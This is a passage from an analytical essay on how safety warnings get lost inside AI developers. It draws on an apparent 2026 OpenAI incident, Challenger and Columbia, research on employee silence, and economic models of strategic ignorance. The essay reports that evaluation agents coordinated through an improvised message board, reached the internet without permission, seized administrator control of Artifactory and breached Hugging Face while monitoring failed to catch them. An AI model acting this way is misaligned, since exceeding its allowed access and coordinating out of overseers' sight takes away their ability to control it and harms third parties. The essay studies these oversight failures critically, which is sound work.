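Only the emails clearly implicate senior leaders. The restart on 7 July implicates the leaders of incident response and whoever approved it, who may or may not have been executives. The failures in May and June were those of a team and on-call staff well below executive level. They fit what the sociologist Diane Vaughan calls structural secrecy, in which an organisation's division of work hides information from decision-makers. Senior leaders still bear some responsibility for them, because they decide how staff pass on warnings. A team that sees agents using the internet without permission should already know whom to tell.

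This division of blame is based almost entirely on OpenAI's own account. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company about the break-in the week the technical report came out, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. A company under investigation has an obvious reason to say its leaders did not know. The claim may still be true, but nobody outside OpenAI has checked it.

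Three outside researchers investigated the agents' behavior at OpenAI's invitation. Two came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. They spent six days at the company, reviewed about 1,300 records of individual agents' work and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded the company's safeguards and its own investigation, so *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) contains almost nothing about which employees told whom. The three did not see OpenAI's report before it came out, and confirming its claims was not part of their job.

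OpenAI "gave approval" for the restart on 7 July, so someone decided to resume the tests. Several researchers also said that the models had tended to improvise message boards since at least May. The habit could have been common knowledge in parts of the company, but these conversations took place in late July and August, and the researchers may have learned from the investigation that it went back to May.

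The first agent believed to have taken administrator control of Artifactory, on 26 June, wrote in its reasoning that other agents had built a bulletin board and were helping one another. OpenAI therefore had a description of the problem in its own files a day before the security alert. No one had read it, although OpenAI had far too many such records for people to read them all.

US Senator Blumenthal (2026) wrote to Altman in September to ask when the board's Safety and Security Committee had heard of the breaches. The letter also cites an OpenAI employee who told *Time* magazine that "related incidents have been happening for a while". If staff had become used to agents breaking small rules, that would help explain why neither the team in May nor the on-call staff in June raised an alarm.

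### What hindsight distorts

All of these warnings look clearer now than they did at the time. If on-call staff had looked into 50 alerts from hacking evaluations that summer and 49 had been false alarms, advice to let the tests run would have been right 49 times, and the account of the fiftieth would read just like OpenAI's account of 27 June. OpenAI doesn't say how many similar alerts its staff had dealt with. Hindsight also affects which emails were reported, since reporters looking for warnings after a disaster will naturally pick the ones that came true.

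The wording may also make staff seem better informed than they were. OpenAI's investigators were writing in August, when everyone knew about the message board. The phrase "message board activity" may be their own, and in May the team may have seen only an agent saving oddly named files.

The team in May didn't need hindsight to see that something had gone wrong, because OpenAI had deliberately cut these agents off from the internet. Stopping one evaluation for a few days would also have been a small loss compared with the possible harm.

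OpenAI seems undecided about how much fault to admit. Its technical report says that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while its shorter account says that they "should have", which admits a failure. The shorter account also says that weaknesses in how OpenAI escalated early warnings contributed to the incident.

Hindsight also makes OpenAI's remedies look more effective. The company says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But while investigating, OpenAI tuned its monitors to catch exactly the kinds of behaviour that occurred in this incident. If the current system includes those improvements, its success on the same incident is weak evidence of how it would do on a different one.

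### How OpenAI changed its incident response

The main change is that OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false. On 27 June, staff needed a reason to stop the evaluation and did not think they had one. OpenAI's monitoring software now pages staff about the most severe alerts at any hour, and they may end the experiment. The June alert was not false, so the new rule would probably have stopped the evaluation, provided that the software had rated the behaviour as severe. OpenAI is also building a system to shut down evaluations automatically when nobody responds to a page.

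OpenAI now requires the software for all evaluations and reinforcement learning in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. This much broader requirement covers runs like ExploitGym's, where a gap in coverage had left the agents unmonitored.

Other changes address the failures in May and on 7 July. OpenAI is writing a protocol that lists the behaviour staff must escalate, including unauthorised coordination between agents, and specifies which teams must join the response. If it works, a team that sees a message board will no longer have to decide whether it is interesting enough to report. The protocol will also set out who can pause a test and who can approve a restart. The restart rule depends on the escalation rule, because even a named approver would have needed to know about the message board before the restart on 7 July.

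These changes would have done little for the two employees who wrote the emails, because no incident had happened yet for them to report. A separate rule from September that lets staff flag incidents has the same limit. The employees were complaining about how the company ran its tests, and executives had already rejected their complaint. OpenAI's published plans also don't say how serious an incident must be before staff have to tell the chief executive or the board.

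## How do warnings get lost on the way up?

Some of OpenAI's staff knew about the agents' message board weeks before July 2026, but the leaders responsible for handling incidents apparently did not. Organisational researchers have tried to explain failures like this since the 1950s. Some explanations concern how an organisation is structured, and would apply even if everyone in it were eager to pass warnings on, while others concern why people keep quiet.

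### Conclusions travel and evidence stays behind

James March and Herbert Simon gave one of the earliest explanations, which they called uncertainty absorption, in *Organizations* (1958). Someone studies a body of evidence, draws a conclusion and passes on only the conclusion, so the next person can't see how shaky the evidence was.

Suppose a model scores 57% on a test of hacking ability with a threshold of 60%, and the tester suspects that faulty marking lowered its score by two or three points. She tells her manager that the model is probably just below the threshold. He writes "below threshold" in his summary, and the executive who reads it tells the board that the tests raised no concerns. Each of them fairly summarised what they heard, but the manager left out the tester's doubt, so the practical problem is how to shorten a result while still saying how uncertain it is.

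What Diane Vaughan calls structural secrecy can stop a warning even earlier. PSNet's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005), a summary of Vaughan's book for people who work on patient safety, describes knowledge scattered among silos. A warning can be lost this way even if nobody is hiding it, because the person who knows about the problem may have no reason to talk to the person who decides.

Vaughan's better-known idea is the normalisation of deviance. People see something they did not expect, study it and decide it is acceptable. They then compare the next surprise with the one they accepted. Eventually they stop seeing the problem as a warning, so they see no reason to report it.

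### The Challenger launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets. The contractor, Morton Thiokol, sealed each joint with two rubber O-rings, the second as a backup.

The engineers had expected no damage to the rings, but a shuttle came back with some. They worked out that the second ring would hold if the first failed, and accepted the risk. Vaughan (1997), in *Targets for Firefighting Safety*, considers this first acceptance the critical decision. In January 1985, a shuttle that had stood on the launch pad through three nights at about −7°C returned with the worst damage so far. The engineers suspected the cold, but they thought such weather unlikely to recur and did not hurry to collect data on temperature. By mid-1985, rings were eroding on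 every flight. The engineers found this reassuring because they had predicted the erosion, and it seemed to confirm that they understood the joint.

Reports to senior officials also left out the problem. In 1986, the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, had placed a formal constraint on launches because of the rings and then waived it six times in a row. Jesse Moore and Arnold Aldrich, the senior officials responsible for the launch, didn't know about the constraint or the waivers. Mulloy's project didn't class the erosion as an anomaly, so Aldrich's office received no anomaly reports about it. The readiness paperwork for the flight was several inches thick but didn't mention the rings. A task force of engineers was testing the joint, but it didn't report to Aldrich's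 level. Marshall also dealt directly with headquarters on funding for new booster casings, so Aldrich never saw a budget request that might have led him to ask questions.

The night before the launch shows uncertainty absorption almost hour by hour. At 8:45 pm Thiokol's engineers in Utah, who had faxed about 14 charts to NASA managers in Alabama and Florida, began a conference call with them. The engineers recommended not launching below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest launch so far. The forecast for launch time was about 26°F (−3°C). Mulloy disputed their reasoning. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was appalled but would not launch against the contractor's advice. When someone asked Roger Boisjoly, one of the Thiokol engineers, to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't.

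At about 10:30 Thiokol's staff left the call to talk among themselves. Boisjoly and a colleague kept arguing against the launch until they saw that nobody was listening. A senior executive then told the vice-president for engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and four managers decided to recommend launching. One of them read out the new recommendation when the call resumed. A NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke, so the listeners in Alabama and Florida didn't learn that engineers in Utah still objected. The only written account they had from Thiokol after its private discussion was a signed fax in favour of launching.

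About half an hour later Mulloy and his manager, Stanley Reinartz, telephoned Aldrich. They discussed the ice on the launch pad and the ships that would recover the boosters, but not the rings. Mulloy, who worked at Level III, later explained that the rings were "clearly a Level III issue that had been resolved". At 5 am the two men told William Lucas, the director of Marshall, that Thiokol had raised a concern and that everyone had settled it. Lucas did not tell Aldrich or Moore, because he wasn't in the reporting line for launches. After the accident Moore, Aldrich, the launch director and the head of the Kennedy Space Center all told the commission's chairman that they had not known about Thiokol's objections.

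Mulloy and Hardy heard the engineers' evidence for two hours and gave reasons for rejecting it, but the finding never reached the officials above them, who might have disagreed. The same can happen at any company where a middle manager settles a dispute in good faith and tells superiors only that it has been settled.

### Was it a failure of communication?

*The Challenger Accident*, a chapter in NASA's history of the Marshall center, disputes the commission's verdict and argues that the investigators judged earlier events in light of the explosion. Marshall's managers had studied the joint for years, believed it was safe and told their superiors so. Their engineers were not afraid to speak up either. Leon Ray, who had criticised the joint since 1977, told investigators that he felt free to telephone anybody. In January 1979 he and his boss sent managers a memo calling the design "completely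 unacceptable". The managers received the warning but gave more weight to a series of successful test firings.

This is a good argument against the view that engineers' fear explains the disaster. It weakens March and Simon's account much less, because managers who report that a disputed joint is safe are absorbing uncertainty. The same chapter gives an example from 1980, when Thiokol classified the joint as having a working backup. Thiokol admitted in its report that nobody could verify the backup once the pressure in the motor passed about 40% of the expected maximum. Anyone who saw only the classification would have thought the second ring was a reliable backup.

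Vaughan also disagrees with the commission, but on different grounds. By her account, some engineers had favoured launching but only the opponents testified, and all but two engineers thought the analysis against launching was flawed. She also found that the managers had followed every launch rule, and concluded that the disaster was a mistake, not misconduct. Aldrich, by contrast, told the commission that the rules required managers to bring critical problems to him. Both could be right about the rules, since Mulloy had stopped regarding the rings as a critical problem, and a rule about reporting critical problems only works if managers can still recognise them.

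NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003, after a piece of foam struck its wing during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes how engineers presented a damage analysis that they called incomplete and uncertain. A manager summarized it informally aloud for the team in charge of the mission and left out the uncertainties. The board also found that NASA's preflight reviews lost information at every stage, partly because each summary had to be shorter than the last and each group had to reach a consensus. In both the Challenger and Columbia accidents, managers asked engineers to prove that flying was unsafe, when engineers normally had to prove that it was safe. The engineers did not have the data to prove it was unsafe, and in Columbia's case they were asking for images of the wing to get that data.

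The similarity between the agency's two failures supports Vaughan's theory less strongly than it appears to, because she largely wrote the chapter that compares them and applied her own theory in it. The details about the briefing are still good evidence, since they would matter whoever had noticed them.

### Why people keep bad news to themselves

Even an organisation with short reporting lines could lose warnings because its staff don't want to give them. In 1970 the psychologists Rosen and Tesser called people's reluctance to deliver bad news the "mum effect". *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin, 2003) reviews later research suggesting that the effect is stronger when the listener is the speaker's boss. Employees seem to filter bad news most when they hope for promotion and don't trust their supervisor, although the evidence on this is inconsistent.

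Morrison and Milliken argued in 2000 that silence can also be collective, and called this organisational silence. A new employee hears from colleagues that speaking up is dangerous or pointless, and perhaps sees what happened to somebody who tried. She may then keep quiet without testing whether her own boss would listen.

For the 2003 study, researchers interviewed 40 full-time employees, all part-time business students at a large city university, to find out how common such experiences were. Thirty-four of them (85%) recalled at least one important issue they had felt unable to raise with a boss. About half (51%) said they were generally comfortable speaking up, 23% said they were not, and most of the rest said it depended on the person or the subject. Their most common reason for staying silent was fear that others would see them in a bad light, for instance as troublemakers, and that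 this would damage relationships they valued.

The 85% is less alarming than it looks because it includes employees who reported only one occasion. The sample was also small, and the employees had volunteered for a chance to win a restaurant voucher. None of them was reporting on the safety of an AI model. The findings on which subjects people avoided are more useful. Most of those who could speak about only some things said they could discuss particular tasks but not wider problems with the organisation, and 35% of the whole sample had kept quiet about how the organisation worked or performed. If testers at AI developers are similar, they will report a bad score more readily than they will tell an executive that the testing schedule is too short.

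Employees appear to stay silent partly because they feel powerless. NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don't Speak Up* summarises a laboratory experiment, a survey of healthcare workers and a survey of employees in many industries, all of which linked silence to feeling powerless. The link was weaker when the supervisor seemed open to concerns.

The sociologist Ron Westrum classified organisations by how they handle information. In the words of *The case for change*, an article on aviation workers, pathological organisations hide it, bureaucratic ones restrain it and generative ones value it. In Westrum's classification, pathological organisations also punish people who bring bad news, while bureaucratic ones neglect them and generative ones train people to bring it.

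OpenAI would fit all three of Westrum's types. The three safety researchers it dismissed in October 2026 would presumably call it pathological. Its on-call staff seemed bureaucratic in June when they let a strange experiment run because it did not fit their idea of a security incident. But OpenAI also lets any employee ask for a summary of the test results, which is generative behavior. Westrum's types may describe a team better than a company, since a tester mainly cares how her own manager reacts.

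### Four handovers and a second channel

An organisation can lose most of its warnings even if nobody in it is especially careless. Suppose a warning has to go from a tester to the author of a report, then to a review group, then to the chief executive and finally to the board, roughly as at OpenAI. If each of the four senders passes it on with probability 0.8, regardless of what the others do, the chance that it reaches the board is 0.8⁴, or about 0.41, so about 590 out of 1,000 warnings never arrive.

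Suppose the tester can also reach the board another way, perhaps through a hotline, and that this works half the time. If it works or fails independently of the ordinary chain, half of the 590 lost warnings would still reach the board. The chance that the board hears a warning becomes 1 − (0.59 × 0.5), or about 0.70. That is better than the 0.51 from removing one of the four handovers, and slightly better than the 0.66 from persuading all four senders to pass on 90% of warnings.

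The gain is much smaller if the two channels fail together. Suppose the manager who trims the reports also screens messages to the hotline. In the worst case, the 500 warnings that get through the hotline include all 410 that would have arrived anyway. The hotline adds only 90, and the chance that a warning arrives rises to just 0.50. The channels are most likely to fail together when the warning criticizes a decision by the chief executive, such as a release date, because everyone who handles it has the same reason to hesitate.

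The four senders may not be independent either. If they share a belief about what is normal, they will tend to pass on the same warnings and drop the same ones. More warnings could then reach the board, as many as 80%, but the missing 20% would be those that contradict what everyone already believes, as the worries about the O-rings did.

### How far this fits AI developers

The evidence is strongest for structural secrecy, and it comes from the message board at OpenAI. It is less clear whether separating safety staff from product staff also causes warnings to get lost. The mix of people on OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group should let some findings pass between the two groups.

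Short launch schedules probably make uncertainty absorption worse, because reviewers with as little time as OpenAI's had for GPT-4o must rely more on other people's conclusions. But nobody has shown that a particular doubt about GPT-4o got lost this way. Fast growth could plausibly cause warnings to get lost too, since new employees may not know whom to tell, but nobody has traced a lost warning to it in any of the known cases.

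A report that the US State Department commissioned from the company Gladstone AI offers some evidence on whether staff feel heard. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) reports that Gladstone spoke to more than 200 experts, including employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic. One employee said that an unnamed developer's wish not to slow down had led to what the report called a "lax approach to safety". Another thought that their employer could not contain the kind of system it expected to build soon. Gladstone's chief executive, Jeremie Harris, said that many of those who shared concerns expected to lose their influence over future decisions if they went public.

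These interviews show that some developers had worried employees in 2024, but not how common such worries were. Perrigo doesn't say how many of the 200 worked for developers, and Gladstone published only selected, anonymous remarks. Staff who are content with how their company treats warnings also have less to tell a contractor writing about catastrophic risk. Most importantly, the employees were complaining about what their managers wanted, and those managers may have understood the warnings clearly. Asking a random sample of each developer's testers Milliken's questions would be far more informative.

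One remark in Perrigo's article resembles the normalisation of deviance. Edouard Harris, Gladstone's chief technology officer, said that people working on the newest models compared the process to Russian roulette, in which each harmless pull of the trigger encourages another. The physicist Richard Feynman had made the same comparison about the shuttle while serving on the Challenger commission. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board objected that a roulette player knows he might die, whereas NASA's staff had persuaded themselves that each flight was safe. By that standard, the people Harris was quoting had not normalised the danger. Their leaders may have normalised it, but Harris's remark is not evidence that they did.

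### What the account leaves unexplained

All these theories explain why findings don't reach leaders much better than they explain why leaders don't act on the findings they receive. Two OpenAI employees emailed executives about poor monitoring, and the executives rejected their warning. GPT-4o's testers had told company leaders about the short schedule. In the dispute over the Deployment Safety Board, by Murati's account, the wrong information came down from the chief executive, which theories about how news travels upward do little to explain.

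The theories are also easy to fit to a disaster after the fact. Any large organisation has specialised teams, short summaries and employees who want promotion, so an investigator who looks for a lost warning after a disaster will usually find one. NASA completed 24 shuttle missions before Challenger and another 87 between Challenger and Columbia, even though the board that investigated Columbia thought the faults behind the first accident had never been fixed. The theories fit the successful flights about as well as the two disasters, so nobody could use them to decide which flight to stop.

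A fairer test would begin before anything goes wrong. A developer could pick 50 findings at random from the past year and ask its executives which ones they had heard of and what they remembered. If warnings are getting lost in handovers, executives should know less about findings that passed through more people, and should remember conclusions better than doubts. If they know about most of the 50 and have done nothing about them, the neglect has another cause.

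In the Challenger case, part of the warning did reach Lucas. He told the commission he was certain he would have objected had he known that almost all of Thiokol's engineers opposed the launch. Yet he also admitted hearing, on the morning of the launch, that some people at Thiokol had at first recommended against launching below 53°F. He had seen the signed fax and did not ask what had changed their minds. The fax may have satisfied him. But asking would have told him that almost all the engineers were opposed, and an official who wanted the launch to go ahead had little reason to ask.

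## Can leaders gain by not looking?

Nobody can tell whether William Lucas trusted Thiokol's fax or preferred not to ask about it. People sometimes choose not to learn something because knowing it would create problems for them. Economists call this strategic ignorance, and the leaders of an AI company could have reasons to avoid learning what a safety evaluation found.

### When free information can hurt

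Someone who decides alone and answers to nobody can't lose by getting free information, because she can always ignore it. Suppose releasing a model is worth 100 to a chief executive, but there is a 20% chance that the model is dangerous, in which case the harm would subtract 300. If she releases it untested, she can expect to gain 100 − 0.2 × 300 = 40. A free test would let her release the model only if it is safe, which is worth 0.8 × 100 = 80 on average. If the harm would subtract only 40, she would release the model whatever the test showed, so the test would neither help nor hurt her.

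Information can hurt her only if having it makes her old choice harder or worse for her. The most obvious way is through blame, because people tend to judge a leader more harshly for releasing a model she knew was dangerous than for releasing one she had failed to test. The law may treat her differently too. This matters only if somebody can find out what she knew. Reading a result alone on a screen might leave no trace, but an email or the minutes of a meeting can come out in a lawsuit, as OpenAI's old memos did.

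A leader might also avoid a finding because she distrusts her future self. *Strategic Ignorance as a Self-Disciplining Device* (Carrillo and Mariotti, 2000) models a person who is tempted by something that may harm her later, and who can find out for free how harmful it is. For example, she may not smoke because she believes that cigarettes are very dangerous. If she learned that they were somewhat less dangerous than she feared, she might start, and smoke more than she now thinks wise. So she may prefer not to learn more. In the same way, an executive could refuse to see an early test score because a good one would tempt her to cut the remaining tests short. But refusing would make her more cautious, so this is a poor explanation for why companies release models with too little testing.

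### The leader's choice in numbers

With blame added to the example, a leader who knows of a bad finding has to hold the release and gets nothing. A leader who didn't look releases the model and incurs a penalty of 40 if harm follows. For simplicity, harm always follows when the finding would have been bad.

| | Model is safe (80%) | Model is dangerous (20%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| She looks | 100 | 0 | 80 |
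| She doesn't look | 100 | 60 | 92 |

She gains 12 by not looking, even though looking is free, because after a bad finding she could no longer release the model and accept the loss of 40.

Real tests aren't free. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power it needs. Let B be the value of release, q the chance of a bad finding, H the penalty for a leader who didn't look, and c the cost of looking. Looking is worth (1 − q)B − c and not looking is worth B − qH, so a leader gains by looking only if H is greater than B + c/q.

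If looking is free, the penalty has to exceed 100. If looking costs 5, it has to exceed 125. With the same cost, the penalty has to exceed 600 if only one model in 100 is dangerous, and 5,100 if only one in 1,000 is. The leader pays for the test every time, but it saves her from the penalty only in the rare cases when it finds a danger. Rare dangers therefore need much larger penalties, and they are also the ones a leader can most easily persuade herself to forget.

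The penalty also has to reach leaders who didn't look, because punishing only those who knew can backfire. Suppose a release earns a leader 100, the model has a one-in-five chance of being dangerous, and the penalty for knowingly releasing a dangerous model is 70. If she looks and finds that the model is dangerous, she will release it anyway and keep 30, so looking is worth 86 on average. If a regulator raises the penalty above 100, she will hold a dangerous model back, and looking is worth only 80. The higher penalty makes her act more carefully on the findings she has, but it also makes her less willing to look.

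A leader responds to the penalty she expects, which may be much smaller than the one on paper. If a dangerous model causes harm only half the time, and outsiders trace only one harm in five back to it, a fine has to be 1,000 to deter her as much as a penalty of 100 that she is sure to face.

The loss from a bad finding is probably smaller than in the model, because a held release is rarely worthless. Engineers may fix the problem in a few weeks, or the company may have something else to launch. OpenAI's leaders had agreed to release an earlier, tested version if GPT-4o's results were alarming. If a fallback like that were worth 70, looking would yield 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 70 = 94, slightly more than the 92 from not looking. A good fallback can therefore make a leader want to know the result, even if no new penalty is added.

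### Experiments on wilful ignorance

*Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* (Spiekermann, 2013) describes the best-known test of whether people avoid free information, a game that the economists Dana, Weber and Kuang published in 2007. Each participant chose either $6 for herself and $1 for a stranger, or $5 for each of them. When participants could see all the payments, 74% chose the equal split.

For other participants, the experimenters hid what the stranger would get. They still knew which option paid them $6, but there was an even chance that this option was also better for the stranger. They could find out for free by clicking a button. Of these participants, 44% didn't click, and 86% of those took the $6. When the $6 option did come at the stranger's expense, only 37% of participants chose the equal split, half the share in the open version.

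Participants may have stayed ignorant simply because clicking was a nuisance. *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Larson and Capra, 2009) replaced the button with two folders, one that revealed the stranger's payment and one that didn't, so that staying ignorant took as much effort as finding out. The study also kept choices anonymous, even from the experimenters. Of the participants who had to choose a folder, 53% still chose to stay ignorant, and all of them took the larger payment. Nobody could have blamed them, so they may have been protecting their opinion of themselves. But only 54 students took part, and half of them had no decision to make.

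*Ignorance by Choice* (Vu, Soraperra, Leib and colleagues, 2023) combined the results of many such experiments, with 6,531 participants in all. On average, 40% of participants avoided the information. Writing for SPSP, a society of social psychologists, Vu reports that 55% chose the generous option when they could see the consequences, and 39% when they could avoid seeing them. That drop of 16 percentage points is smaller than in the original experiment but still large, given that participants could have seen the consequences with a single click.

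It is harder to show that people avoided the information on purpose. Vu points out that participants who chose to see the payments were 7 points more likely to be generous than those who were shown them automatically. If people had stayed ignorant only because they were confused or distracted, those who chose to look should have been no more generous.

The psychologists tho Pesch, Baumert and Fiedler think this explanation is incomplete (*Evidence for multiple motivational accounts of willful ignorance in prosocial decision making*, 2026). A participant who doesn't know what the stranger will get has no reason to turn down the extra dollar, so she will seem selfish even if she just wasn't paying attention. They therefore had 878 people make several decisions online over ten days. When participants chose between money for themselves and money for a charity, 23% didn't look at the charity's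 payment. When they chose between two charities and had nothing to gain themselves, 20% didn't look, and 13% didn't look even when one option was plainly better for the charities and there was no trade-off.

The researchers compared each person's decisions and estimated that only about 21% of the ignorance in the first situation fitted a strategic motive, meaning that the person was generous when she could see the charity's payment but ignorant and selfish when she could avoid seeing it. A third came from people who ignored the information in all three situations, which looks like inattention. Another 19% came from people who seemed to dislike making trade-offs. These motives are inferred from patterns of behaviour, and some participants didn't fit any pattern, but the estimates are a good reason not to assume that an executive who leaves a report unread is protecting herself. She may be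 busy, or dread having to choose between a launch and a safety team's objections.

Leaders may be less likely to avoid safety findings, whatever their motive, if avoiding them takes effort. Grossman (2014), in *Strategic Ignorance and the Robustness of Social Preferences*, found that 45% of participants stayed ignorant when they had to click to learn the stranger's payment. The share was 25% when they had to click either way, and 3% when they had to click to stay ignorant. OpenAI's 2025 rules let a chief executive approve a release without reading the report on the tests. If the main results appeared on the approval form, the chief executive would have to make an effort to avoid them.

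Not every experiment finds the effect. *No Moral Wiggle Room in an Experimental Corruption Game* tested for it among people who could take bribes and did not find it. One reason might be that people don't need an excuse if they don't think they are breaking a rule. Similarly, a chief executive who sincerely believes that releasing her model will do more good than harm may have little reason to avoid looking at a bad result, and may read it carefully and release the model anyway.

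### What a six-dollar game can't show about executives

Participants in these games mostly had about a dollar at stake, while an executive may have billions. This difference could make executives either more or less likely to avoid information. Larger rewards make ignorance more tempting, but executives also have more reason to learn the truth when the possible harm is greater, especially if it would damage their own company.

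An executive also has testers who can bring her a result she didn't ask for, and directors who may later ask why she didn't read it. Laboratory participants usually decide once, among strangers. But an organisation offers ways to avoid knowledge that don't exist in the laboratory. An executive can shorten the tests, cut the testing team's budget, or let it be known that she prefers good news. She may never face a choice as clear as a button marked "reveal". Spiekermann also observes that people find it easier to keep a convenient belief when everyone around them shares it. This may apply more to a company rushing to launch a product than to 54 students in separate booths.

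The experiments therefore show that ordinary people often avoid easily available information about harm to others, and that some do so for selfish reasons. They can't show how often executives do it, which would require a study of executives.

### Release dates, investors and rivals

A company loses more by holding a release when it faces competition. If it has announced a launch date, or promised investors a new model before a funding round, launching on time may be worth much more than launching a month later. In the example with a fallback, holding was worth 70, which was just enough to make looking worthwhile. If a rival's launch would reduce that to 30, looking would be worth 86 and not looking would still be worth 92. The leader would then do better by not looking, even though the danger and the penalty are the same as before.

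Some evidence suggests that release dates affect how companies test. When two employees complained about poor monitoring, OpenAI executives reportedly cited the release schedule, and the company's leaders set the launch date that left one week to test GPT-4o. There is less evidence that fundraising has a similar effect, and no known case connects a neglected finding to a funding round or a share offering. OpenAI even decided in September 2026 to delay its initial public offering, according to NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026).

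Executives also argue that holding back alone does little good. If a competitor will release an equally dangerous model next month, a developer that waits prevents at most a month of harm and may lose its customers. Anthropic goes further in its current safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). It argues that the world could end up less safe if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, because the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful ones could no longer do useful safety research.

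This argument is about what to do with a finding, but it may lead leaders to neglect findings as well as overrule them. A leader who intends to release the model whatever the tests show has little use for the tests, and may cut them short if they take time or money. This could be a mistake even if she is right about her rivals, since she might learn from the results which safeguards to add or whom to warn.

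She may also be wrong about her rivals, whose model might be less capable than hers, better protected, or further from release than she thinks. If the leaders of every company assume that the others will go ahead, they will all go ahead, though each might have preferred to wait. An argument for doing what one already wants to do also deserves extra suspicion. In an experiment by Bicchieri and Chavez that Spiekermann describes, a proposer could offer a recipient an equal split of $10, keep $8, or toss a coin to choose between the two. The coin toss favoured the proposers, and 81% of them thought it fair, compared with 51% of the recipients. The proposers also greatly overestimated how many recipients would agree with them.

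### Safety rules that depend on rivals

OpenAI wrote a version of this argument into its safety framework in April 2025. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI says, "we may adjust our requirements". It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge that it was adjusting them, and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when it appeared. The conditions are fairly demanding, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met them.

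That wording may not last, since OpenAI is rewriting the framework, but it does not appear to have published a replacement yet.

Anthropic has changed its rules more thoroughly. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company used to promise to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the required protections in place before its models reached the next level of ability. Anthropic dropped that promise in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments didn't make sense if competitors were "blazing ahead" (quoted in PC Gamer).

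In the version that took effect on 8 July 2026, Anthropic still commits to delay in some circumstances. These commitments cover "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers or that have helped double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay as needed to match or exceed their protections.

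Neither commitment covers the case where a close rival has weak safeguards, which is when the pressure to release would be greatest. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the commitments don't cover, so its leaders could still decide to wait, but they haven't promised to.

Other companies may have done the same. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that outside reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause near dangerous thresholds. The institute has long called for stricter limits, and several of its reviewers share its concerns, but Anthropic's own text confirms that Anthropic made this change.

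Looser rules may make leaders more willing to look at test results. In the table, the leader gained by not looking because a bad finding forced her to hold the release. A strict promise to pause has the same effect, so it gives leaders a reason to hope that the tests find nothing, and perhaps to avoid tests that might find something. Leaders who are free to release the model whatever the result have less to fear from testing. But they may then read a terrible result and release the model anyway, so a looser rule could reduce neglect without making anyone safer. There is no evidence that Anthropic's old promise led anyone there to avoid a test.

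A strict rule can avoid this problem by blocking release when a leader hasn't looked. In 2024 Anthropic began to require a positive case that a model was sufficiently far from its danger thresholds. If a leader can't release a model without such a case, she gets nothing by not looking, instead of 92. The rule's effect then depends heavily on how good the case has to be, since a few easy tests might satisfy an undemanding reviewer.

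### The case against strategic ignorance

Some of what AI leaders have done is hard to reconcile with a wish not to know. OpenAI's extra monitoring takes a lot of computing power that it could have used for training or customers. By August 2026 it had also paused two weeks of reinforcement learning aimed at deployment and put its largest planned run on hold, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). But OpenAI did all this after the break-in at Hugging Face, so it is better evidence that leaders respond to penalties than that they would have looked without one.

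Leaders have also publicly called for slower development. Dario Amodei and Sam Altman did so in September, and OpenAI said it would support international standards on when development should slow or stop, even if this held back its own models. In October it asked for government measures that "shift incentives" (*Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*). On 30 November it proposed that developers agree on limits and show that their safeguards work before going past them, but it didn't specify the first limit. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarises OpenAI's reasoning that a company holding back alone can lose ground to competitors.

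But an executive can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still avoid a finding that would force her company to slow down first. OpenAI's reasoning suggests that its leaders feel the competitive pressure that would make ignorance attractive.

A stronger objection is that serious harm would be very bad for the company whether or not its leaders had known about the danger. Customers might leave, and governments might restrict its models. If the harm would reduce a leader's payoff by 300, as in the first example, not looking is worth 40 and looking is worth 80, so even a completely selfish leader would want to know. Strategic ignorance should therefore be most tempting when the harm would be slow, spread over many people or hard to trace. A break-in leaves records on the victim's servers, but if a model made a million people slightly worse at judging medical advice, it might take years for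 anyone to connect the harm to the company.

No document made public so far shows an AI executive trying to stay ignorant. According to Murati, Altman wrongly told her that a model didn't need a safety review. Skipping the review would have left OpenAI's leaders knowing less, but nothing shows that this was his purpose. The executives who answered the two employees' emails also chose, in effect, to learn less about what their models were doing during tests. They gave as their reason the time monitoring would take, which is the ordinary cost c, and not a fear of what they might find.

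The lack of documents is not very reassuring, because someone who wants no record of what she knew is unlikely to write that down. A developer could instead check when its executives open test results, which its computer systems probably record. If executives are merely busy, they should neglect results that could delay a launch about as often as other results. If they open the results that could delay a launch mainly after the model is released, they are probably avoiding them.

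## Do the evaluations give leaders something to act on?

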